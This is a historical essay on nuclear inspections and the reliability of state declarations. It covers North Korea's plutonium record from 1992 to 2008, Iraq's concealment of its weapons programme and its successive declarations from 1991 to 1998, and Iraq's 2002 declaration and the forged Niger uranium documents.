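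Inspectors needed to know those positions because burn-up varies widely across the core. Suppose a rod's burn-up rises by 50 megawatt-days per tonne each year in one position and by 80 in another. A rod with a burn-up of 400 could then have spent eight years in the first position or five in the second. The core had about 7,700 rods, stacked up to ten deep in 812 channels. The IAEA wanted to take a few hundred from specific places for later measurement.

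The total amount of plutonium in the core would not have shown whether the fuel had been there since 1986 or only since 1989. Albright estimated that the core held 25 ± 8 kg in 1994, enough for four or five weapons, assuming an average burn-up of between 400 and 800 megawatt-days per tonne. To produce 25 kg, the reactor would have needed to run at full power for about 40 per cent of the time since 1986, or about 65 per cent of the time since 1989, and both are believable. The estimate excludes the 6 to 13 kg that North Korea might have extracted from fuel removed earlier.

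North Korea shut down the reactor in April 1994. On 12 May it told the IAEA that it had begun unloading the fuel without the safeguards measures the agency had asked for. It then let inspectors watch the rest of the work but not select any rods. On 27 May Blix warned that almost half the fuel was out and that the chance to select rods would be gone "within days" (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium*). On 30 May the UN Security Council urged North Korea to preserve that chance. But the operators had a new, faster unloading machine and were working around the clock. On 2 June the IAEA declared that it could no longer select the rods it needed.

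North Korea denied that the record was lost. In *Letter dated 6 June 1994 from the Permanent Representative*, Pak (1994) sent the Security Council a defence from the country's atomic energy department. The department said that operators had put 40 rods from four channels into each basket, noted the channel and order of the rods, and shown these records to inspectors every day. The IAEA objected that any later measurement would depend on operators' records it could not verify. The objection was sound, because inspectors had missed the start of the unloading, and operators who wanted to hide an earlier refuelling could have recorded false positions.

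North Korea made a fairer complaint in the same letter. It claimed that in February 1993 it had proposed to clear up the inconsistencies by letting the IAEA check the rods during refuelling, and that the agency had replied that this would not resolve them. By 1994 the agency was calling the measurement of the rods indispensable. If this account is accurate, both sides had changed position. Measuring the rods could have shown whether a large amount of fuel had left the 5-megawatt reactor, but it could not have explained every sample or ruled out extra fuel from the research reactor.

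The Agreed Framework of October 1994 ended the crisis but postponed the question. North Korea froze its main plutonium facilities, and other countries were to supply two reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material. Carlson explains that North Korea did not have to let the IAEA verify its initial declaration until a significant portion of the reactor project was complete. The project never got that far. Meanwhile, American specialists sealed the old fuel rods in canisters. Jon Wolfsthal, who had worked for the US Department of Energy, said at Albright's 2000 talk that North Korea had repeatedly tried to mix up the record of which rods came from which basket, and that some of the history was lost.

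The freeze collapsed at the end of 2002. According to the Congressional Research Service report *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons*, North Korean officials said they had reprocessed all 8,000 rods between January and June 2003. If so, the fuel the IAEA had wanted to measure no longer existed.

### The 2008 declaration

North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006. It then agreed, in talks with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea, to declare all its nuclear programmes. On 8 May 2008 it gave an American delegation the operating records of the reactor and the reprocessing plant. The State Department's *Update on the Six-Party Talks* (2008) gives their length as approximately 18,000 pages, and Dawn's *N Korea takes important step to N disclosure* gives it as 18,822 pages in 314 volumes. The records included daily logs, production notes and receipts going back to 1986, according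 to the Arms Control Association's *NK Delivers Plutonium Documentation*.

Inspectors had been asking for such records since 1992. But Northwest Asian Weekly's *North Korea hints at transparency* (2008) reported that the records covered reprocessing in 1990, 2003 and 2005. If so, North Korea was still admitting to only one reprocessing campaign before 1992, while the IAEA's samples had pointed to at least three. *North Korea's Plutonium Declaration* (Albright, Brannan and Shire, 2008) noted that North Korea also said it had unloaded the core only in 1994 and 2005. If true, that would rule out the large unloading that the IAEA suspected had taken place in 1989.

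North Korea submitted the declaration on 26 June. It was about 60 pages long. According to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, it listed nuclear facilities, the plutonium North Korea had produced and extracted, and how the country had used that plutonium.

Reports of the plutonium figure conflicted, partly because they counted different things. Global Security Newswire reported 30.8 kg of separated plutonium, while The Korea Times (2008) reported 38.5 kg produced in total. The 7.7 kg difference fits the Congressional Research Service's estimate that the fuel not yet reprocessed contained 7 to 8 kg. The service also cites press reports of 37 kg, and the Japanese news agency Kyodo reported a total of 44 kg that included plutonium left in the facilities.

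None of these totals could settle the 1992 question. The Congressional Research Service puts the yield from the 1994 fuel at 25 to 30 kg of plutonium and the contents of the 2005 core at 10 to 15 kg. By these estimates, the two together exceed the declared 30.8 kg, so the declared total could not also include another 6 to 13 kg from 1989. But the uncertainty in Albright's estimate for the 1994 core was 8 kg, about as large as the amount in dispute. North Korea also declared that it had used 2 kg in the 2006 test, whereas outside estimates were 5 to 6 kg.

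To check the records, inspectors would still have needed to analyse the waste and measure the plutonium stuck in the plant's equipment. Siegfried Hecker, a former head of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, said in April 2008 that inspectors could establish the amount of plutonium with high confidence if North Korea cooperated. The Washington Times (2008) reported that the United States was asking for waste samples. American officials announced a verbal agreement on verification in October, but North Korea then said it had not agreed to sampling. Talks in December failed, and in April 2009 North Korea expelled the monitors.

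The Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 23 June, 2008* (2008) summarises a Washington Post report that American analysts had unexpectedly found traces of highly enriched uranium among the pages of the documents. The findings were preliminary. Sources disagreed over whether the uranium came from Pakistan, and nobody knew who had handled the documents or where they had been. Arms Control Wonk's *NORK HEU 3 1/2 Years Old?* (2009) later reported that the US Defense Intelligence Agency had dated the enrichment of one particle, which came from either the documents or aluminium tubes, to mid-2004.

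The June declaration did not cover enrichment. Albright and colleagues had written that January that few people still believed North Korea had a programme to make highly enriched uranium for weapons. North Korea acknowledged an enrichment programme in 2009 and showed American visitors a centrifuge plant in November 2010. The declaration was therefore incomplete, wherever the traces came from, but this did not help establish how much plutonium North Korea had separated before 1992.

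According to Egypt Independent, the IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009. In March 2023, satellite images showed new digging at the Old Waste Site. 38 North suggested that North Korea might be uncovering the old structure to demolish it, or preparing to build over it. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) describes a new half-buried waste store nearby, with nine hatches in its roof, and more digging beside it. If North Korea did bury waste from a 1989 campaign and has left it in place, more than 40 per cent of the waste's caesium-137 remains and can still be measured.

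## Iraq, 1991 to 1998: successive declarations overtaken by evidence

In North Korea the IAEA knew which two sites it wanted to sample but could not make the government open them. It had begun inspecting Iraq a year earlier with far stronger powers, because Iraq had just lost a war. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a coalition led by the United States had driven it out by the end of February 1991. Despite the inspectors' powers, Iraq gave them a series of false or incomplete accounts of its nuclear programme for more than four years. It usually admitted what they could already prove and hid the rest.

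Iraq had been a party to the NPT since 1969. Before the war, inspectors went twice a year to the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre near Baghdad, where they checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Leslie Thorne, who led one of the 1991 inspections, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that these facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site. Thorne adds that the press had speculated for years about the rest, but nobody had given the IAEA any hard information.

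### The powers in resolution 687

The Security Council set the ceasefire terms in resolution 687 on 3 April 1991, and Iraq accepted them three days later. Iraq had to give up any nuclear weapons, any material usable in them, and all related components, research and factories. It had 15 days to declare the location, amount and type of all of it. The IAEA would then inspect, take custody of the weapon-usable material, and destroy, remove or disable the rest. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to do the same for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and let it designate extra sites for the IAEA to visit.

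This went well beyond any safeguards agreement. Safeguards cover nuclear material, so an ordinary inspector has no right to see a bomb design, or a workshop that makes centrifuge parts but holds no uranium, and cannot confiscate papers or destroy buildings. In Iraq the inspectors could do all of this, and could arrive without notice at places nobody had agreed in advance. In August 1991 the Council also demanded a full, final and complete declaration (FFCD) of Iraq's weapons programmes, and in October it approved long-term monitoring.

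The Council also kept an embargo on Iraq's exports until the IAEA and UNSCOM were satisfied. This gave Iraq a strong reason to satisfy the inspectors, either by telling them everything or by convincing them that there was little to tell.

### The April declarations

On 18 April 1991 Iraq declared that it had no nuclear weapons and none of the material, equipment or facilities covered by the resolution. The IAEA could tell this was false because it had been safeguarding nearly 50 kg of highly enriched uranium in Iraq's reactor fuel. It wrote back the next day to explain what Iraq had to list.

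Iraq's second declaration, on 27 April, covered 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a plant at Al Qaim that extracted uranium from phosphate. Iraq listed no nuclear material beyond what it had already declared under safeguards. It omitted much larger amounts of natural uranium, two enrichment plants, the sites where its engineers developed centrifuges, and the places where they were designing a bomb. The IAEA's *Quatrième rapport unifié du Directeur général de l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique* (1997), a report to the Security Council, gives the most complete account of these omissions.

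The first inspection began in mid-May. Demetrius Perricos led 34 people from 20 countries, according to the IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991). Coalition aircraft had hit every important building at Tuwaitha. The team soon found most of the safeguarded fuel. Iraqi staff had moved some of it during the bombing and buried it in pits on farmland. They showed the inspectors the pits and helped them measure the fuel.

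Across the rest of the site, somebody had stripped the ruined buildings of equipment. In one area, they had apparently wrecked some of the buildings further after the bombing and scattered debris from other places. The inspectors also found signs of burned records. They then visited Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, where Iraq said it made electrical transformers. They noticed that the site had needed an enormous supply of electricity and had many identical distribution cabinets, neither of which made sense for a transformer factory.

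### The trucks

Reconnaissance photographs showed that immediately after the team left, Iraqis dug up large discs from a spot outside Tuwaitha and took them away. Experts who had worked on the American bomb project in the 1940s looked at the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya and helped the IAEA work out that Iraq had been enriching uranium with calutrons, which separate isotopes with large magnets. The discs turned out to be parts of the magnets.

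During the second inspection, from 22 June to 3 July, Iraqi officers refused to let the team into a military camp where it knew the equipment had been taken. When they let the team in three days later, the equipment was gone. The IAEA then learned that it was at another camp, near Falluja, and on 28 June the inspectors arrived there without warning. The guards refused them entry. During the argument, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back gate.

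Two others drove after it and caught up with nearly a hundred heavy vehicles. The vehicles had been loaded so hastily that much of the equipment was not properly covered, and the inspectors photographed it in detail. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots, according to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a Federation of American Scientists compilation that draws mostly on IAEA reports.

The inspectors would not have known which camp to visit without intelligence from governments. But with intelligence alone, Iraq could have disputed what the satellite images showed, as North Korea later did. The inspectors' close-up photographs of calutron magnets on the back of a lorry were much harder to dispute.

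### How a calutron works

A calutron turns a uranium compound into vapour, strips an electron from each uranium atom to give it an electric charge, and fires the charged atoms (ions) into a magnetic field. The field bends their path into a circle of radius:

r = (1/B) × √(2mV/q)

Here B is the strength of the field, V the voltage that accelerated the ions, q their charge and m their mass. Only the mass differs between the ions, so heavier ones follow a slightly wider circle. The radius for uranium-238 is √(238/235), or 1.0064, times the radius for uranium-235. Iraq's largest machines bent the beam around a radius of about 1.2 metres. After half a circle the ions are 2.4 metres from where they started, and the two isotopes are about 15 millimetres apart. Two pockets side by side can collect them separately.

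The method is slow and uses a great deal of electricity, which explains the cabinets at Tarmiya. The United States abandoned it after the war, although Gsponer (2001) points out in *Iraq's calutrons* that the method had made the uranium-235 for the Hiroshima bomb. Thorne objects to calling it obsolete, since modern computers and magnets could improve it a lot for a government that didn't mind the cost. It also suited a government that wanted to avoid notice. Iraq initially passed over centrifuges and lasers partly because they would have required it to buy export-controlled equipment.

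Uranium dust from calutrons can contain much less uranium-234 than dust from centrifuges. Centrifuges and the older gaseous diffusion process push all the lighter atoms in the same direction, so they concentrate the trace of uranium-234 along with the uranium-235, and slightly faster. Natural uranium has about one atom of uranium-234 for every 130 of uranium-235, while uranium enriched to 93 per cent by these methods typically has about one for every 90. In a calutron, the uranium-234 lands about 5 millimetres to the far side of the uranium-235, and how much of it the collecting pocket catches depends on the width of the slot and the sharpness of the beam.

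Calutron waste is also distinctive. Commercial plants usually stop when the leftover uranium has fallen to about 0.2 or 0.3 per cent uranium-235, because going further costs too much. A calutron's uranium-238 pocket can contain almost no uranium-235 after a single pass.

Laboratories that analysed samples from the 1991 inspections found particles of enriched and depleted uranium that Iraq's declared activities could not explain. The isotope ratios mattered more than the presence of enriched uranium, because Tuwaitha legally held depleted uranium and uranium enriched to 2.6, 80 and 93 per cent. A particle enriched to 80 per cent might have come from the reactor fuel, but Iraq had declared no source for a particle enriched to 7 per cent. This was roughly the average enrichment Iraq later reported for the uranium its calutrons produced at Tuwaitha.

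The particles were good evidence that Iraq had enriched uranium and of how it had done so, but they could not show how much it had made. Particles had the same limitation in North Korea a year later.

### The July declaration

On 7 July 1991, under growing threat of tougher sanctions, Iraq handed the third inspection team a new declaration. In it, Iraq admitted to enrichment with calutrons, with centrifuges and by chemical methods, and to separating a few grams of plutonium. The declaration listed the equipment and where to find it. Most of it was buried around the desert. Iraqis had tried to blow up some of the magnets, but the metal was too thick.

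Iraq said that the calutrons at Tuwaitha had made 640 grams of uranium with an average enrichment of 7.2 per cent, and that the eight working machines at Tarmiya had made 685 grams at 3 per cent. Together these contain about 67 grams of uranium-235, well under 1 per cent of a significant quantity. But Iraq had designed Tarmiya for 90 machines that would produce 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, and had nearly finished the buildings of a duplicate plant at Ash Sharqat.

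Thorne reports that the declaration also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that Iraq had never reported. The IAEA's later audit shows how some of it had escaped notice. Iraq had reported the uranium concentrate it bought from Portugal, which also reported the sale, and a first shipment from Niger. It did not report a second shipment from Niger or a purchase from Brazil. Neither country was then in the NPT or had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, so neither had to report the sale. The usual comparison of exports with imports could not reveal these transfers because neither Iraq nor the sellers had reported them.

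Iraq maintained that it had complied with the NPT and its safeguards agreement, but on 18 July the Board of Governors found it in non-compliance, the first such finding against any state. Iraq had admitted to importing and processing uranium that it had a duty to report, so the finding did not depend on a refusal of access, unlike the one against North Korea two years later.

The new declaration was far from complete. Iraq told the inspectors about its work on gaseous diffusion but said nothing about it in writing. It revealed its centrifuge factory at Al Furat only at the end of July, and claimed that the factory would make just 200 centrifuges a year. The IAEA judged from the factory's size that it could make perhaps 5,000. Iraq also claimed that its engineers had developed the centrifuges at Tuwaitha, when they had worked at Rashdiya, on the edge of Baghdad, and it denied any work on a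 bomb.

### The documents

On 22 September 1991, acting on intelligence, the sixth inspection team began searching for documents in two buildings in central Baghdad that the secret weapons project had used, and found a large collection. The next day Iraqi officials took most of the documents back by force and kept them for about six hours. They later admitted that they had used the time to catalogue the reports and remove all those from Group 4, the department designing the weapon.

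The inspectors still managed to keep some important papers. They refused to give up what they had collected, so Iraqi authorities held them in a car park from 24 to 28 September while television crews broadcast the standoff around the world. One of the documents was a progress report on an implosion weapon, in which explosives squeeze a core of fissile material until it can sustain a chain reaction. Iraqi scientists had calculated how the core would behave, started on the detonation system, and worked on a polonium-beryllium device to supply the first neutrons. Payrolls and organisation charts showed that the project, code-named Petrochemical Project 3 or PC-3, was large and well funded.

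On 14 October Iraq acknowledged that it had researched nuclear weapons. A week later it admitted that it had built Al Atheer, supposedly a materials research centre, partly for this work. But it insisted that its scientists had only been finding out what a bomb would require, and that nobody had decided to build one. In November, according to the United Nations report on the eighth inspection, Iraqi officials gave vague answers, especially when the inspectors based their questions on the seized reports.

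A swipe sample could not have revealed any of this, because calculations leave no traces of uranium. The papers also let inspectors check Iraq's production figures. According to internal progress reports, none of the calutrons at Tuwaitha had exceeded 20 per cent of its design capacity, which was consistent with the small output that Iraq had declared. The project's engineers had written these reports for their own managers, so they had no reason to play down their results for inspectors.

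The inspectors also learned from the absence of centrifuge documents in the collection, because Iraq had claimed that the centrifuge team worked alongside PC-3 at Tuwaitha. Iraq then explained that a separate organisation had run the centrifuge programme and stored its files elsewhere, and that it had destroyed them during the inspection.

### From 1992 to the summer of 1995

In May 1992 Iraq submitted what it considered to be its FFCD. The IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996) describes a 72-page document, which Iraqi officials said was not meant to stand alone because they had already told the inspectors so much. Iraq's own account, the National Monitoring Directorate's *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997), gives the length as 60 pages. It adds that Iraq produced a longer version of about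 100 pages later in 1992, after some 150 foreign experts had sent back 24 comments.

Inspectors spent much of 1992 demolishing the buildings and equipment they had found. They learned little more about the centrifuges until talks in the second half of 1993, when Iraq named the foreigners who had helped it. Those names allowed the IAEA to trace 100 tonnes of maraging steel, a very strong alloy used for centrifuge rotors. Iraq also admitted that Rashdiya existed, but greatly understated what its engineers had done there.

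In 1994 a member state told the IAEA that Iraq had tried to enrich uranium with lasers. Iraqi officials denied it for several days, then conceded that a small team had begun working on the method in 1981. They said the work had achieved nothing and had stopped in 1987. After August 1995 the IAEA learned that the team had tried another experiment in 1989, also without success.

### The defection and the chicken farm

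In August 1995 Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons industries, fled to Jordan. Not knowing what he would tell the inspectors, the Iraqi government invited them to Baghdad. On 20 August, at the end of their visit, it handed over hundreds of thousands of pages that it said he had hidden at Haider House, his family's chicken farm.

The government made the handover because it feared what Kamel might reveal. Inspectors from UNSCOM and the IAEA did not interview him until two days later, in Amman. According to UNSCOM's *Note for the File*, a record of that evening's interview, he confirmed that the centrifuge team had worked at Rashdiya. Asked why Iraq had concealed this, he replied, "It was the strategy to hide, not to reveal the sites." He said that nuclear work had stopped but that blueprints survived on microfiche, and that officials had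 told staff to take documents home.

The interview also shows why the inspectors could not believe everything they received. That April, the IAEA had received a fax of a letter supposedly addressed to Kamel. Maurizio Zifferero, who led the agency's team, showed him the first page. Kamel said it was a forgery, and Zifferero replied that the IAEA had reached the same conclusion.

Kamel's departure changed Iraq's declarations far more than anything since the trucks. Iraq now acknowledged that it had been trying to produce a bomb at Al Atheer and that Rashdiya had been the headquarters of the centrifuge programme since 1987. Inspectors found that Iraq had made more progress on explosives, uranium metal and a missile to carry the weapon than it had claimed.

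The farm contained about 50,000 microfiche cards, and Iraq later supplied 9 km of microfilm. By August 1996 the IAEA had what looked like an almost complete set of the 1,572 technical reports that PC-3 had issued. But Iraq handed over few of the centrifuge drawings and none of the roughly 170 technical reports and specifications that its German helpers had supplied. The inspectors found it hard to believe that all the rest were gone.

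### The crash plan

Iraq also revealed that in August 1990, soon after invading Kuwait, it had started a crash programme to make a bomb from the uranium in its reactor fuel, which the IAEA had been safeguarding at Tuwaitha.

Iraqi engineers designed and built a chemical plant in a laboratory at Tuwaitha in little more than three months. They planned to begin with 69 unused fuel elements and 38 lightly used ones, and to extract about 26 kg of highly enriched uranium in two or three months. Processing the heavily used fuel would have yielded another 14 kg, but its radioactive fission products made this harder. Iraq planned to enrich some of the uranium further with 50 centrifuges, and then convert it to metal for the core of the weapon.

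By December 1990 the engineers were testing the plant with natural uranium. They said they were ready to start on the fuel in early January and had asked Kamel for permission, but never received it. They had gone as far as removing the end caps from three fuel elements. Bombing wrecked the building later in January.

IAEA inspectors counted all this fuel on 19 and 20 November 1990, while Iraq was preparing a plant on the same site to dissolve it. They counted it again in May and June 1991. Nothing was missing either time, so the declaration was correct, and the material balance did not reveal the plan. If the engineers had started in January and kept to their schedule, they could have processed the first batch by March or April, before the next routine inspection was due.

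Accounts differ on how close this brought Iraq to a bomb. In its 1996 report the IAEA estimated that Iraq could have had enough uranium for one low-yield device by the end of 1991, but Iraqi scientists said they could not have assembled it before the end of 1992. In Amman, Zifferero described the crash programme to Kamel, who answered "no, not true". Kamel then said Iraq had already decided to use the French-supplied fuel but its centrifuges were not ready. He seems to have disputed when Iraq made the decision and how far the work had got, more than whether it intended to use the fuel. The IAEA also had the plant's drawings and technical reports, which support the government's account.

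Blix told the Security Council that Iraq had left the fuel intact, but not "out of respect for legal commitments". The IAEA said the plan itself breached the safeguards agreement, but inspectors could not have discovered it by measuring the fuel.

### The full, final and complete declaration

These disclosures made the 1992 summary useless. In November 1995 the IAEA asked Iraq for an FFCD that a reader could understand without other documents. Iraq delivered a draft of more than 1,000 pages, in six volumes, on 1 March 1996. The inspectors went through it in two rounds of meetings, looking for contradictions and asking for original papers to support each statement. Iraq supplied most of a second draft in June, and on 7 September it submitted what it called the final version, with more than 1,600 pages.

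Iraq kept revising the declaration. The IAEA sent 71 comments in January and February 1997, and Iraq answered with 30 pages of additions. Further meetings in May and July led to more changes. By then the declaration and its annexes came to about 2,000 pages, and in March 1998 Iraq put the whole text on a computer disk.

The two sides blamed each other for how long this took. The IAEA complained that Iraqi officials interpreted its questions as narrowly as they could and corrected only the errors it had pointed out. Iraq complained that its experts had to write from memory about events more than five years old, because inspectors had taken all the reports out of the country. Iraq's complaint was reasonable, but the inspectors also had good reason to take the reports.

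The table sets out how long Iraq's main claims lasted.

| Date | What Iraq declared | What contradicted it | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 April 1991 | No weapon-usable material or related facilities | The IAEA's records of highly enriched reactor fuel | 1 day |
| 27 April 1991 | Safeguarded material, 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and the Al Qaim plant | Calutron parts photographed on trucks | 2 months |
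| 7 July 1991 | Three enrichment methods, but no weapon work | Documents seized in Baghdad | 11 weeks |
| Summer 1991 | Centrifuge development at Tuwaitha | Iraq's partial admission about Rashdiya in 1993 and a fuller one in August 1995 | 2 years, then 4 |
| October 1991 | Weapon research, but no attempt to build a bomb | Admissions and documents after Kamel's defection | Nearly 4 years |
| May 1992 | A 72-page summary of the whole programme | The laser work, then the crash plan | Over 2 years, then over 3 |
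| 7 September 1996 | The "final" FFCD | A few undeclared calutron parts, dug up by May 1997 | 8 months |

Inspectors disproved Iraq's early claims within weeks because they could find the buildings and heavy machines involved. Claims about what Iraq's scientists had intended, or about small teams whose files Iraq had kept from inspectors, lasted for years. Inspectors disproved those only when a government passed on information or an insider left the country.

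### A technically coherent picture

By October 1997 the IAEA believed it had a "technically coherent picture" of the programme. It had compared Iraq's account of each project with the seized documents, the condition of the buildings, the equipment that suppliers said they had sold, and the time and money available. If Iraq had secretly done much more, at least one of these should have shown signs of it.

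The uranium plant at Al Qaim shows how such a check worked. The plant's designers had expected it to produce 103 tonnes of uranium a year, or about 618 tonnes over the six years it ran. Iraq declared only 109 tonnes. It could have hidden 500 tonnes, so inspectors examined the plant's daily production reports for 1986 to 1990. The acid feeding the plant had contained only about 60 per cent of the expected uranium, and had flowed at about half the intended rate. The plant had recovered 78 per cent of the uranium instead of 93 per cent, and had run for 214 days a year instead of 317. Combining the four shortfalls gives:

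0.60 × 0.50 × (78/93) × (214/317) ≈ 0.17

Seventeen per cent of 618 tonnes is 105 tonnes, very close to the declared amount. The daily reports were Iraqi documents and could have been false, but the inspectors also took ore from the mine that supplied the plant and calculated from it how much uranium the acid should have contained. A forger would have had to keep the ore, the flow, the storage tank levels and the barrel serial numbers consistent over several years.

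The inspectors needed Brazil's help to account for the uranium dioxide it had supplied to Iraq. Iraq said that it had received about 27,000 kg and used 4,422 kg, which should have left about 22,600 kg, but the store held much less. Iraq could not produce the shipping documents and said that nobody had weighed the second delivery. In 1994 the Brazilian government confirmed that it had sent only 24,260 kg. The inspectors could then calculate that Iraq had used 3,600 kg and account for the rest. The apparent diversion was the result of bad bookkeeping, which had overstated both the amount received and the amount used.

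When the IAEA added up its uranium accounts, slightly less than 3,000 kg of natural uranium remained unexplained, or 1.5 per cent of the material that Iraq had processed. It would contain about 20 kg of uranium-235. The agency thought that ordinary losses, the bombing and Iraq's attempts to hide material could explain the gap, but it could not rule out that Iraq had salvaged and kept some uranium.

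The IAEA found no sign that Iraq had built a nuclear weapon or made more than a few grams of weapon-usable material, and no remaining equipment that could produce such material in useful amounts. It repeated these conclusions the following year. It had found no significant contradiction between the FFCD and its own picture of the programme.

But the IAEA would not certify the declaration as complete. Iraq might have had a duplicate plant or a project that did not fit the pattern, and inspectors could easily miss centrifuge parts or copies of weapon drawings. The agency wrote that some uncertainty was unavoidable in any countrywide search for easily hidden items, and that governments would have to decide how much to accept.

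### The questions that remained

In 1997 the IAEA asked Iraq for more information on five subjects: how it had organised the concealment, how much foreign help it had received, how far it had got with the weapon design, when it had abandoned the programme, and what it had bought secretly after the war.

Iraq replied that it "never had a concealment strategy" and had only reacted to events. This is hard to believe. Kamel had told the inspectors the opposite, and Iraqi officials had mentioned a government committee, set up in June 1991, whose tasks included reducing the effects of the NPT violation "to the minimum". The officials later said no such committee had formally existed, and blamed Kamel for hiding the farm documents without the government's knowledge.

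Iraqi officials also gave unreliable answers about foreign help. In May 1997 they said that Iraq's intelligence service had played no part in buying equipment. When the inspectors produced documents showing that it had, the officials said its role had been so small that they had forgotten it.

Iraq said that it had stopped work on its nuclear programme in January 1991 and formally abandoned it in April. The IAEA thought this was inconsistent with Iraq's hiding of documents and equipment until August 1995. The inspectors had also traced a machine for making carbon-fibre centrifuge rotors, which left Switzerland in February 1991, travelled through Singapore and reached Jordan that July. However, Iraq had started the purchase before the war and the machine never reached Iraq, so it is weak evidence that work on the centrifuges continued. A government might also stop work but keep its drawings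 hidden in the hope of starting again later.

The Iraqi government said it had cooperated fully. It accused the IAEA of prolonging the embargo over trivial details by sending questions in small batches, timed so that Iraq could not answer them before each report to the Security Council. It had some grounds for complaint. The IAEA took four months to comment on the September 1996 text, and Blix himself said that further investigation had reached "a point of diminishing returns". But Iraq refused for a year to add a chapter summarising what its scientists had achieved. It supplied a summary in spring 1998, which the IAEA found consistent with what it already knew.

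By then, inspectors were spending most of their time on monitoring. They had carried out more than 1,000 monitoring inspections since 1994, mostly without notice, and had found no forbidden activity. A dispute between Iraq and the UN kept them out of the country for 23 days in October and November 1997. When they returned, they made more than 40 inspections to restore the monitoring system. The IAEA then concluded it was "highly unlikely" that Iraq had used the gap for forbidden work, according to the United Nations' *IAEA Calls It 'Highly Unlikely' That Iraq Engaged in Proscribed Activities* (1997).

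The next gap was much longer. The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not resume inspections under the Security Council's resolutions until November 2002, ten days before Iraq delivered its next declaration.

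## Iraq, 2002 and 2003: a declaration wrongly disbelieved

When the Security Council adopted resolution 1441 on 8 November 2002, weapons inspectors had been away from Iraq for almost four years. The IAEA had visited once a year to check the uranium it kept there under seal, and had studied satellite images, but it could not tell whether Iraq had resumed weapons work. The resolution gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm and 30 days to submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" of its nuclear, chemical, biological and missile programmes. The IAEA, now led by Mohamed ElBaradei, would examine the nuclear part. His predecessor, Hans Blix, ran the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which had replaced UNSCOM and would examine the rest.

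Iraq handed over a declaration of about 12,000 pages in Baghdad on 7 December 2002. The general in charge of preparing it told reporters that Iraq was "empty of any weapons of mass destruction", as Burns and Sanger reported in *Iraq Says Report to the U.N. Shows No Banned Arms* (2002). He was right about nuclear weapons, but the American and British governments did not believe him.

### Why governments expected a lie

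Iraq had earned this distrust. Leaders of the inspection team told Burns and Sanger that Iraq had already made at least eight "full and complete" declarations about its various weapons, and that each had omitted entire programmes. American analysts also remembered underestimating Iraq. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, recalls in *Spies, Lies, and Weapons* that before the 1991 war his colleagues had thought Iraq much further from a nuclear weapon than it was.

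American officials also said that they had new intelligence. The day before the handover, one of them spoke of "significant concerns" that Iraq was assembling centrifuges to enrich uranium. The official added that this was "not a court of law" and that the US government would go by the preponderance of the evidence. Others said that an accurate declaration would not be enough unless it led inspectors to hidden arms or to irrefutable evidence that Iraq had destroyed them, a requirement that a government with no weapons and poor records could not meet.

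### The nuclear part

The nuclear part of the declaration came to about 2,100 pages in English and 300 in Arabic, according to the IAEA's *News Update on Iraq Inspections* (2002). Six of its seven volumes covered the programme before 1991. In the seventh, Iraq stated that it had practically ended all this work in April 1991 and had since used only radioisotopes for medicine, farming and industry.

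In its *Preliminary Analysis of the Nuclear-Related "Currently Accurate, Full and Complete Declaration" (CAFCD)*, the IAEA told the Security Council that it had compared the first six volumes with the 1998 version of Iraq's FFCD and found no substantive changes. Iraq's account of 1991 to 1998 also agreed with what inspectors had seen in those years. Iraq supplied no new documents on weapon design or centrifuges, although the agency had wanted more on both since 1998. But the agency did not regard these as unresolved disarmament issues, because it had removed all of Iraq's weapon-usable material by early 1994. It needed to find out whether Iraq had restarted anything after the inspectors left.

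### How gaps became evidence

The gaps were wider in the chemical and biological parts. Iraq had declared that it once made 8,500 litres of anthrax and later destroyed it all. UNSCOM had calculated that Iraq's equipment could have made about three times as much, and Iraq could not prove that it had made only the declared amount.

On 19 December Blix told the Council that most of the open questions remained open because Iraq's account lacked supporting evidence, not because anything contradicted it. He mentioned a few exceptions, including signs that the anthrax figures might be wrong. The Acronym Institute's *Provisional Assessments of Iraq Weapons Declaration, December 19* (2002), a collection of that day's statements, shows that Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, responded to the same gap by treating an estimate of what Iraq's equipment could have made as an amount that Iraq possessed.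 Powell first said that Iraq "could have produced" 26,000 litres of anthrax, then complained two sentences later that the declaration did not mention "this stockpile".

The State Department issued a list of omissions the same day. In it, the department asked why Iraq was hiding its supposed efforts to buy uranium from Niger. But an accurate declaration would also have left out a purchase Iraq had never attempted, so the omission could count against Iraq only if there was good independent evidence that it had tried to buy the uranium.

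### The Niger documents

Iraq denied the uranium claim, and in January 2003 the IAEA reported that it could draw no conclusion without "more specific information". Nobody had given the agency any details to test. President George W. Bush nevertheless cited the claim in his State of the Union address on 28 January, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*.

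The United States gave the IAEA the documents behind the claim in February, about two months after faulting Iraq for the omission. They were about six letters and other messages, supposedly between officials in Niger and Iraq, about a sale of uranium between 1999 and 2001. Jacques Baute, who led the agency's Iraq team, and his staff needed only a few hours to see that they were fakes, according to Prospect's *Niger, lies and uranium*. A letter dated 10 October 2000 carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989, and sources told CNN (2003) that it was on paper from a military government of the 1980s. They described the president's signature, which was also forged, as "childlike".

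The IAEA then compared the form, contents and signatures of the letters with genuine correspondence from Niger's government and concluded that the letters were forged. Outside experts agreed. The forger had made the kind of mistake that inspectors look for in false declarations. A letter's date, signatory and letterhead must agree with each other and with public facts about who held office at the time.

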